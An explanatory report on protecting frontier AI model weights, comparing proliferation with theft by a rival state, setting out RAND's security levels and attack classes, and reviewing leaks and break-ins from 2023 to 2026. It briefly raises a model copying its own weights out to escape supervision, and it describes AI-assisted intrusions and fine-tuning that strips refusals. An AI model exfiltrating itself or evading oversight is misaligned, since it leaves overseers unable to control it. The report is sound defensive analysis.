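# Guarding frontier AI model weights: preventing wide spread or preventing theft by a rival state

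## What model weights are and whom they are guarded against

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A developer starts with a mathematical structure, called the architecture, runs very large amounts of text and other data through it, and adjusts the numbers step by step until the outputs become useful. The finished weights hold the model's abilities and are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their time. The leading American developers of these models mostly keep the weights on servers they control, and customers use the models by sending requests to those servers, an arrangement known as API access.

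People who want model weights guarded disagree about the main danger. Some want to prevent proliferation, the spread of weights to many actors, including terrorists and criminals. Others want to prevent theft by a rival state, which in most of the literature means China. Many of the same precautions serve both aims, but how strong they must be, which employees a company can trust and how many people may use the model depend on the aim.

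### A file worth hundreds of millions of dollars

Developers of closed models rarely disclose the size of their weight files, but Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, gives a fair idea. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights and test scores close to those of closed American models from the same summer. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, that makes about 1,400 gigabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the actual download at 1,561 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

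Producing a file of model weights costs far more than copying it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The developer also has to gather the data and work out the training methods. A thief who copies the weights gets the results without the expense or the work.

Another reason RAND concentrated on weights is that they are easier to guard than a model's architecture. Many employees need to know the architecture, and an engineer can leak it from memory. The weights can take up a terabyte, which is too much to memorise, and few employees need to read the whole file, so a company can restrict access to it and watch for large transfers.

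While the developer holds the only copy, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of customers who misuse it. Someone who runs a copy elsewhere is not subject to the filters or the monitoring. The refusals are part of the weights, so the copy keeps them, but a short round of further training on harmful examples (fine-tuning) can erase them. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, concludes in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that almost nothing then stops the holder from abusing the model.

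The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. A thief cannot easily bring out knowledge that the model never had. However, the model may also lose useful abilities, in medicine or biology for instance, and the developer bears that loss even if nobody steals the file.

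### How each aim fails

Preventing proliferation means keeping weights from many actors, especially groups outside any government's control. The clearest failure is one copy on the public internet. Hosting sites such as GitHub can take the file down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it again. The developer also cannot force corrections onto copies it does not control. By early 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A copy held by a single criminal group is a smaller failure, but each new holder might misuse the file or pass it on.

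Preventing theft by a rival state means keeping weights from one particular, highly capable government and the firms it supports. This fails completely if the rival secretly obtains even one copy, and the developer may never find out.

In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state that stole an American model would keep the theft quiet, because using the model openly would harm it diplomatically. The developer could also identify a stolen copy, for example by training the original to give a hidden response to a secret phrase and then trying that phrase on the suspect model.

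Skilled state hackers can stay hidden for a long time. Nevo describes the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers put a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed, targeted more than 200 of them, and had undetected access for about 14 months. Apart from leaks, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That record should reassure people worried about proliferation more than people worried about a rival state, because publicly available copies are easy to find, while a careful government would leave little evidence of a theft.

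Weights that become public also reach the rival state, but a rival that steals them may keep its copy secret. The theft still creates a second place to steal the weights from, and governments guard secrets imperfectly. Nevo notes that both Iran's secret nuclear programme and most American national security agencies have suffered breaches.

The two dangers also differ in how long they last. If a state steals a model to compete economically, the model loses value as newer ones appear, although Nevo thinks the theft could still put the state years ahead of where it would have been. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to newer models.

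### What a thief might want

Banerjee calls the post hastily written, and it gives reasoning without cases, but it covers the topic well. Selling access to a stolen model would earn little, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI on price, and the company whose model was stolen could release a better one. A thief might instead sell the weights themselves to another government for $100 million or more. Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much if open-weight models, which anyone may download, are only a couple of months behind. Resale matters to both aims of guarding weights, because each sale gives another party a copy and the buyer may be the rival state.

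Ideology is purely a motive for proliferation, because activists who believe that AI should be free to all might publish the weights. When the motive is misuse, the likely thief depends on the intended use. A small group might attempt bioterrorism, while mass surveillance requires the reach of a state.

One reason to prevent theft by a rival state is that it could gain early access to an unreleased model. Banerjee imagines a future model, used only inside OpenAI, that makes AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and leap ahead. The country would gain far more from using the model than from studying its weights, which would reveal the architecture but little about the training methods, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents.

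Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, since it might copy its weights to an outside computer to escape supervision. This threat is separate from both wide spread and theft by a rival state, though some defences against copying weights out would also make it harder.

Even authors who share this list rank its entries differently. Banerjee thinks that theft by weak groups is very unlikely and that states are the worse threat in any case. Nevo worries most about someone abusing a model to do something terrible, regardless of who it is.

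### What it takes to run a stolen model

To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the architecture, software that implements it, engineers and chips. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one participant guessed that a thief with only the weights would need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years of work, depending on how many novel techniques the developer had used. They thought this scenario unrealistic, because a thief who reached the weights could probably take much of the code as well.

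Even when a developer publishes a model's design, as with Kimi K3, the software to run it can take a lot of work. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes redesigning part of the memory management in vLLM, a program for running AI models, to suit Kimi K3. With that work done, Hyperstack had the model answering requests the day after its release, on 32 rented Nvidia H100 chips, eleven minutes after starting the software. On newer hardware, the model barely fits on one server with eight B300 chips, according to vLLM. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median asking price of $544,280 for a server of that type.

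Suppose that a thief steals a closed model of the same size. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, so a copy running on 32 of them costs about $94 an hour. Suppose also that a small group runs three copies, while a state such as China runs as many as it can on a tenth of its chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total equal to about two million H100s, a tenth of which is about 200,000.

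The example takes its output speed from a test by the cloud company Lambda, in which 16 Nvidia B200 chips handled 32 requests at once and generated 298 tokens (word fragments) a second.

| | Small group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | 96 | 200,000 |
| Copies running | 3 | 6,250 |
| Cost for 30 days at rental prices | $204,000 | $425 million |
| Requests handled at once | 96 | 200,000 |
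| Words generated per day | 58 million | 120 billion |

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. An H100-equivalent measures computing speed and ignores differences in memory. Output also depends heavily on the task and the tuning. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports thousands of tokens a second per chip on coding work, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

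A small group that obtains the weights avoids a training bill of hundreds of millions of dollars, and running the model costs it about as much per month as a small office. That already gives the group more text than it can read. If one answer supplies the missing step in making a pathogen, running a thousand more copies of the model would add little to the harm. Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that many recent models perform better when they use more computing power on a question. A group with only a few questions can afford that, so more models become dangerous in its hands.

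The state wants a workforce for research, espionage or industry, so the harm it can do grows with the number of copies it runs. Ord argues that theft becomes less attractive at this scale, since the thief still pays the full cost of running the model. In the example, running the copies for a month costs about as much as training a frontier model. The state therefore mainly gains time, or an ability it cannot yet build for itself. A shortage of chips limits what the state can do with the stolen weights, but would hardly affect a group that needs 96 chips. This is one reason export controls on chips cannot replace security against small groups.

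The rival also depends on where the developer is based. It is usually China for an American company, and would be the United States for a Chinese company that kept its weights closed. The United States has far more hardware than China for running stolen weights. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. A hostile state with few chips gains much less competitive advantage from theft, and the danger it poses is closer to that of a well-funded terrorist group.

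### Centralised or distributed

Writers on weight security use "centralised" and "distributed" to describe development, storage and use, which can vary separately. Development is centralised when one organisation trains the frontier models and distributed when many do. Each additional developer has weights worth stealing and its own standard of security.

Storage is a question of how many places hold copies of the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in chip memory, says that training tends to run on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while serving customers spreads copies across rented chips, shared data centres and distant locations. Even a single national project could therefore have its weights in dozens of buildings if it served a large public.

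Many people can use a model even when few hold its weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access from models no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to weights that anyone may download. Users hold the weights only if they can download them, although API customers can train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Someone who fears proliferation may accept millions of users if monitoring catches the dangerous ones. The number of buildings and staff with access to the weights matters more to someone who fears a rival state, because a capable intelligence service needs to compromise only the weakest of them.

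## RAND's five security levels

How strongly a company must guard its weakest building depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks into five classes by the skill, time and money behind them, and proposes a level of defence to match each class. Later writers use these levels, SL1 to SL5, as shorthand, whether they worry more about weights spreading widely or about a rival state stealing them.

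### How RAND arrived at the levels

Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, eight as senior security staff. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insiders, meaning people with authorised access who steal or leak. The company staff knew what their employers could implement, but they also had a stake in how much the recommendations would cost.

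The team drew on the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, which are methods an attacker could use to get closer to the weights. They range from ordinary phishing emails to a military takeover of a data centre. RAND sorted them into nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing logins, breaking access controls, bypassing access controls, exploiting AI software and models, eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and pressuring or persuading people. The team included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret.

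The team then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The score applies to a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The score also allows for attackers who could use a method but would find it too risky. The experts commented on drafts and argued over them in workshops, but most gave a view on fewer than half of the methods. RAND describes the results as a rough centre of expert opinion rather than a mathematical average.

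These judgements help rank threats and find gaps that a security team has overlooked. They cannot give the chance that someone will steal a particular company's weights, because they are based on a target with weaker security than a frontier developer should have, and they treat each attack method separately. They are least reliable for attacks by states, which the experts disagreed about, though they largely agreed about amateurs and criminals. Many experts with a national security background said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on publicly known cases will be too low.

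### Five classes of attack

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5.

| Class | Rough size of the operation | Typical attackers | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone, or groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
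| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Leading state hacking groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 |

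A system reaches any level from SL1 to SL4 if it can probably stop most attacks in the class with the same number. RAND worded SL5 more cautiously, requiring a plausible claim that the system stops most top-priority operations.

SL3 is the natural starting point for preventing proliferation. The attackers it covers include terrorist organisations, criminals who might sell the weights, and employees who might publish them out of conviction. SL2 is too low for this aim because it leaves out insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 may also be too low if the weights must be kept from hostile governments. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, so governments much weaker than China's can afford a $10 million operation.

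The security level needed to prevent theft by a rival state depends on how high a priority the weights are for that state, because the classes describe operations rather than attackers. The top states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. SL4 would be enough if China treated an American company's weights as a routine target, but the company would need SL5 if China put them near the top of its list.

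When a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, spending $10 million to steal it is clearly worthwhile for a state. Spending $1 billion makes sense only if the model offers the state something it cannot quickly buy or build, such as much faster AI research. The security level a company needs therefore rises with the abilities of its models. Attacking an extra target also costs less than these budgets, since state hackers reuse tools and access they have built up over many years.

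### From SL3 to SL5

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of measures that any well-run technology company takes, such as prompt software updates, strong logins, encryption and security tests by outsiders. The harder measures begin at SL3, where the company has to assume that an attacker already has unexpected access or knowledge.

At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places and stops even authorised staff from freely copying them. RAND suggests several ways for researchers to keep working:

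- They can use functions that the security team has checked, for example one that takes in text and returns text. The check has to be strict, because a function that returns a single weight looks harmless but can run billions of times.
- They can run any code they like beside the weights, on a server that lets out very little data, for example less than 1% of the weights' size per year.
- They can work with the weights directly in a room whose network has no outside connection, and where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

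RAND suggests giving at most 100 people access to the output-limited servers, 50 access to the isolated room and 20 permission to copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. Employees with access go through extensive screening every six months.

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The output limit becomes a physical one, such as a low-bandwidth cable, and applies to everything that leaves the protected area, including answers to customers. RAND gives an example limit of 5% of the weights' size per year but wants more research on the figure. Requests to the model pass through simple, specialised chips that cannot run arbitrary programs, so an intruder has little to exploit.

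Another SL4 measure is confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or crossing a network. But to run the model, the chip has to decrypt the weights, and an intruder who controls the server can copy them then. Confidential computing prevents this with a sealed area in the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. The sealed area generates the decryption key, never releases it, and runs only code that the company has audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the response, but it cannot send out the weights.

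The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. It was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024, and RAND's benchmark requires protection against physical tampering, which the versions then available on AI chips did not provide.

At SL5, training and at least part of the research take place on a completely isolated network. To serve customers, RAND proposes a new device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that stores a secret key and uses it on request without ever releasing it. The AI version would hold the weights, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, with no function for reading the weights out. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left basic questions open, including whether one box should be able to copy the weights to another. SL5 also calls for armed guards, a rule that nobody may be alone with the system,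 and software from in-house developers or an extremely reliable source.

The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after all the others had failed. So many layers are needed because states can collect large numbers of zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. A criminal group might buy one for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Nevo describes a cheaper route for China, whose rules oblige researchers and organisations with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers.

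For example, if an attacker has an 80% chance of breaking any one layer, the chance of breaking all of them is 64% with two layers, 41% with four and 17% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, which is hard to achieve when several depend on the same supplier's chips or the same administrator.

### Attacks that matter mainly against states

RAND counted eight methods that are probably infeasible for OC3 attackers and below but feasible for states. Its table of scores contains nine, all of which score 1 for OC3, and RAND gives the number as about a dozen in its summary.

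| Method | What the attacker does | OC4 score | OC5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoors | Gets a secret weakness into widely used security products | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction | Works out the weights from a very large number of the model's answers | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | Infers secrets from a machine's power use, sound or timing | 2 | 3 |
| Evading physical access controls | Disables or deceives electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 3 | 5 |
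| Breaking into secure hardware | Drills, freezes or disrupts a protected chip to read its contents | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | Sends a trained team, with violence if necessary | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | Seizes the building with soldiers | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate placement | Trains an agent and gets them hired | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | Uses an investment or business deal to obtain access | 3 | 5 |

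Nevo illustrates side channels with RSA, a common form of encryption. RSA relies on multiplying and squaring numbers, and a computer uses different amounts of electricity for the two operations. Someone who measures the power use can work out the numbers and break the encryption within minutes. Many experts think such signals are too slow to carry a whole set of weights, but a decryption key is much smaller, and an attacker who has it can unlock a stolen copy of the encrypted weights.

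In candidate placement, a state gets its own agents hired by the target company. It can train them long before it chooses a target, because many employers look for similar qualifications. RAND's examples include Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, who passed secrets to the Soviet Union. An ordinary background check may miss someone whose career a foreign intelligence service has planned.

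The scores make the boundary between states and other attackers look sharper than it is. A score of 1 still allows up to a 20% chance of success. RAND's example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data centre, where attackers incapacitated a guard and stole servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. For model extraction, RAND cites researchers who recovered part of several OpenAI models through normal API access. A company that stops at SL3 still faces these risks but accepts them as small.

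Bribery and extortion are not mainly state methods. RAND gave each a score of 4 for both OC3 and OC4. Recruiters can also pretend to be anyone and choose a story that fits the employee's beliefs. An engineer who thinks AI should be open to all might give weights to supposed activists who work for a foreign intelligence service. The company would have to stop this engineer whether it feared a public leak or theft by a rival state.

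### What the higher levels cost

RAND does not estimate what the levels would cost, but many of the measures would clearly slow a company down. Even at SL3, much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings would become unusable, because it needs full access to the weights. At SL4, the most common machine learning platforms would probably fail the security review, so the company would have to secure them or build its own. Changes to the code that handles the weights would wait at least 24 hours so that several people could check them. The security team would grow from at least two dozen people to about 100 and could veto product decisions. RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet the SL4 requirements.

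At SL5, security comes before keeping the service running. If the model stops working, engineers are not allowed to connect outside equipment to the isolated network to find the fault. If someone loses a key, nobody can recover the data it protects.

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to have the option of SL5. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) describes further staffing difficulties. American security clearances take too long for the industry, and many technical employees are not US citizens. Dividing knowledge into small compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would reduce productivity too much. Few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

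In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4. If so, most could not yet reliably protect their weights even from criminals and their own employees. Because the measures build on one another, people who want to prevent wide spread and people who want to prevent theft by a rival state could support the same next steps.

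The two aims call for different choices at the top of the scale. A company at SL3 can still serve the public through an API and use a dedicated cloud network. Thiergart considers it an open question whether a company at SL5 could keep answering users' requests at all.

### What the experts disagreed about

Experts disagreed, for example, over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

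Nevo uses a calculation to argue that few people should have full read access to the weights. If a company gives 50 employees this access and is 98% confident that each of them would not steal the weights, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%. That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak.

The result depends heavily on the 98% figure, which is illustrative rather than measured. With 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance of a leak among 50 people is only about 5%. With 98% confidence, the chance is 33% even among 20 people. The calculation also assumes that employees act independently and that anyone who wants to steal the file succeeds.

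The restricted interfaces RAND recommends make theft less likely to succeed. They also narrow the dispute, because a company can employ many researchers while letting very few people copy the weights. The remaining disagreement is about researchers whose work requires direct access.

The experts also disagreed about output limits. Supporters considered them extremely useful and thought companies could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work, while opponents considered them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits depend on text output being tiny compared with the weights. They protect less if a thief can compress the weights or use only part of them, and RAND thinks both are plausible. They would also stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. That would most harm efforts to prevent proliferation, because small models are the easiest for small groups to run.

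Experts disagreed most about what would stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 in 2024, and that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was not feasible. It thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, probably with help from national security agencies. If the pessimists are right, SL5 would at best delay a determined state and raise its costs. Thiergart is confident that companies can at least make attacks much more expensive.

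### One scale for two aims

RAND defined the scale so that each class of attacker has all the abilities of the classes below it. A company that can stop leading states can therefore also stop terrorists and disloyal employees. The assumption is reasonable as far as skill goes, because a capable state can hack, buy or recruit almost anything or anyone that a criminal group can.

Insiders fit the scale less well. A disloyal employee has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but already has access to the company's systems. RAND put both in OC3 because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. SL3 therefore combines two sets of measures that, as RAND acknowledges, only partly overlap. Updating software, for example, does not stop an engineer who has permission to read the weights. A company with strong defences against hackers but weak ones against its own staff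 falls short of SL3, and its security level does not show which defences are missing.

The overlap is still large because outside hackers often take over an employee's account. In a breach at the password manager LastPass, attackers exploited outdated software on an employee's home computer, recorded the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive material. Strict limits on what each employee can do would also restrict an attacker who steals that employee's login.

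The OC3 scores can also make terrorists look more capable than they are, because RAND scored each method by the most capable attacker in the class. The 4 for bribery and the 4 for finding zero-days may describe different attackers, and a terrorist organisation may be good at neither.

The scale also doesn't account for the number of attackers. SL3 means that a system will probably stop an OC3 attack, but RAND gives no percentage for "probably". If the system stops 95% of such attacks and 50 groups each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. A single success could put the weights on the public internet. Few states can mount an OC5 operation, so a company worried about China faces fewer but much stronger attempts.

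Preventing proliferation may therefore require security well above SL3. Some SL4 measures, such as physical output limits, could be worth having even for a company that does not expect to keep out a determined state.

RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign government working in secret. It warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

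### What has changed since 2024

RAND offered the levels as a rough guide and warned that they were neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules. In a later report, RAND examined how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards and what AI developers could learn from them. A separate SL5 standard appeared in 2026. That July, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the method to the know-how behind AI models, with 44 attack vectors and its own five levels.

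The feasibility scores are probably the most dated part of the 2024 study. RAND expected the scores for phishing, password cracking and attacks on AI systems to change quickly, but did not say the same about finding zero-days, which it scored 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals. In May 2025, Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Models have become much more capable since then.

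If AI now lets one person do what used to take a professional team, more attackers belong in OC3 than RAND assumed. This mainly makes it harder to prevent proliferation, because states already had the top score for finding zero-days. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but they have to install the fixes before an attacker strikes.

Thiergart also wants companies to treat their own AI models as a new kind of insider, one that may act with more autonomy than existing insider programmes can handle. RAND's five classes describe only human attackers, so they offer little guidance on how tightly a company should confine a model that might try to copy its own weights.

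## Leaks and break-ins from 2023 to 2026

In two known cases, outsiders obtained the weights of a leading developer's model. Both times, the weights apparently came from someone the developer had allowed to hold a copy. In the other known incidents, outsiders accessed code, designs, messages or business records, which are more useful to a competitor or a rival state than to a terrorist group.

| Became public | Who acted | What they reached | Weights? |
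|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anonymous user of the forum 4chan | Meta's LLaMA models | Yes |
| January 2024 | Employee of a Mistral customer | A compressed Mistral model | Yes |
| March 2024 | Google engineer Linwei Ding | Designs for AI chips and computing systems | No |
| July 2024 | Unnamed hacker | OpenAI employees' messages | No |
| September 2026 | Three researchers at Hacktron | OpenAI's code repository | No |
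| October 2026 | The security startup Cathedral | Anthropic's business records | No |
| October 2026 | An OpenAI engineer, according to the charge | An executive conference room | No sign of it |

### How LLaMA spread

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan. A torrent lets people download files from one another, so each new holder can supply others. If every holder passes on one copy a day, one copy becomes more than a thousand in ten days. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but these could not remove copies from private computers.

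Other people soon made the weights easier to use. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that shrinks each weight to four bits, so that the smallest LLaMA model took up about 4 gigabytes and ran on a laptop. The same month, a Stanford University group reported that it had spent less than $600 training this model to follow instructions. After the leak, Meta could no longer control who ran the models or how people changed them.

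Meta clearly failed to prevent proliferation when LLaMA leaked, but the leak probably did little harm. LLaMA was weaker than the best closed models of its time, and in July 2023 Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak therefore gave the public this kind of model less than five months early.

Public weights also reach rival states. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Meta was giving its models away by then, so the researchers did not need a leaked copy.

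### The Mistral leak

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a compressed copy with a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its model. Mistral made little effort to get it back, and Mensch only suggested that the uploader credit the company.

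This leak is also relevant to proliferation, and neither leak required hacking. The developers had sent copies of the weights to people outside, so security inside their own buildings would not have prevented the leaks, but giving those people API access instead would have. A company that worries only about wide spread can therefore remove one proven cause of leaks fairly easily, although some customers want to run models on their own machines and some research requires the weights.

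### Know-how taken from Google and OpenAI

The Google case is the clearest example of theft for the benefit of a rival state. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and uploaded more than one thousand over about a year. Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped Ding avoid detection. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

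American prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or a body it controls, but not that the government had ordered the theft.

Ding's files did not include model weights. They would have been nearly useless to a small group, which cannot build a data centre for training frontier models, but they could save a Chinese company years of engineering. Ding's method of pasting material into a notes application would have worked badly for weights, because a terabyte of data is too large to copy that way. Limits on large transfers, which RAND recommends for protecting weights, would probably not have caught him copying a thousand documents.

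In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the code or the systems OpenAI uses to build its models. Executives told staff that April, but the public did not learn of the breach until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to CryptoSlate, the executives did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and saw no threat to national security.

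That reasoning makes sense if the main danger is a rival state. It is much less reassuring to anyone worried about proliferation, because a private individual who obtains weights may publish or sell them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, drew a different lesson and warned the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from the Chinese government.

### Hacktron at OpenAI

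In July 2026, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI's systems with help from Claude, the AI model of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. According to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), they got from a flaw in OpenAI's public discussion forum to its main code repository in less than 72 hours.

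OpenAI's forum ran on software called Discourse, which used an open-source tool to process images. A specially made image could make the tool run an attacker's code. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* that the tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an attack that worked on the researchers' own copy of the forum but failed on OpenAI's, which stored program data at random places in memory. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which soon found a way around this protection.

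The researchers found login tokens on the forum's server. These are strings of characters that prove a user has already signed in. Some belonged to OpenAI employees, and the tokens also worked on ChatGPT. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code, so the researchers could reach that code too. They proposed a harmless change to one document as proof, then stopped. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500.

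Accounts differ on how much they read. Plumb writes that they stopped before reading any source code. 张, retelling the *Wall Street Journal*'s report in Chinese in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, writes that they opened some files and stopped when they realised the material might be sensitive. OpenAI acknowledged only "limited" reading of code changes and of information about the repository.

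According to the *Journal*'s sources, the repository held OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but no weights. The break-in is therefore mainly relevant to preventing theft by a rival state, which could use those secrets to train its own models. The researchers did not test how much further they could go, so the break-in does not show how well OpenAI protects its weights.

The operation was small, which matters for both aims. Three people worked for three days, well within RAND's OC2 class, which covers several weeks of work by a capable professional. The researchers had a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic reserves for qualified security professionals, but 张 cites the security company ThreatDown's finding that criminals can buy access to similar accounts for as little as $800.

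### Cathedral at Anthropic and the hidden recorder

In October 2026, Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through business software that Anthropic uses, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached some data in its sales, personnel and IT systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, pay and job offers, and messages among the data. Anthropic said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. It also said that Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

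Business records could still help someone who wants the weights. An intelligence service might learn from pay records and messages which employees have access to the weights and which are unhappy or short of money, and details of job offers could help it place its own candidate. A criminal group could use the same records for bribery or extortion. However, it would need to get past the protections around the weights, which are usually much stronger than those around sales software.

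The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of access to its weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty. A recorder cannot capture a weight file, but it could pick up plans, training methods or passwords. The accusation alone does not show whether the case bears on preventing wide spread or preventing theft by a rival state, since a foreign government, a competitor or an investor might all want to know what executives discuss.

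### Why a state's theft might be missing from the record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights apart from leaks. That still holds in early December 2026. As far as anyone has disclosed, neither the Hacktron nor the Cathedral break-in reached the weights, and no government or company has confirmed a theft elsewhere.

The count of two public leaks is probably close to the true number, but secret thefts by states are much harder to count. Suppose states stole weights four times between 2023 and 2026, and each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. The chance that none would be public is 0.9^4, or about 66%. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that states have not stolen weights.

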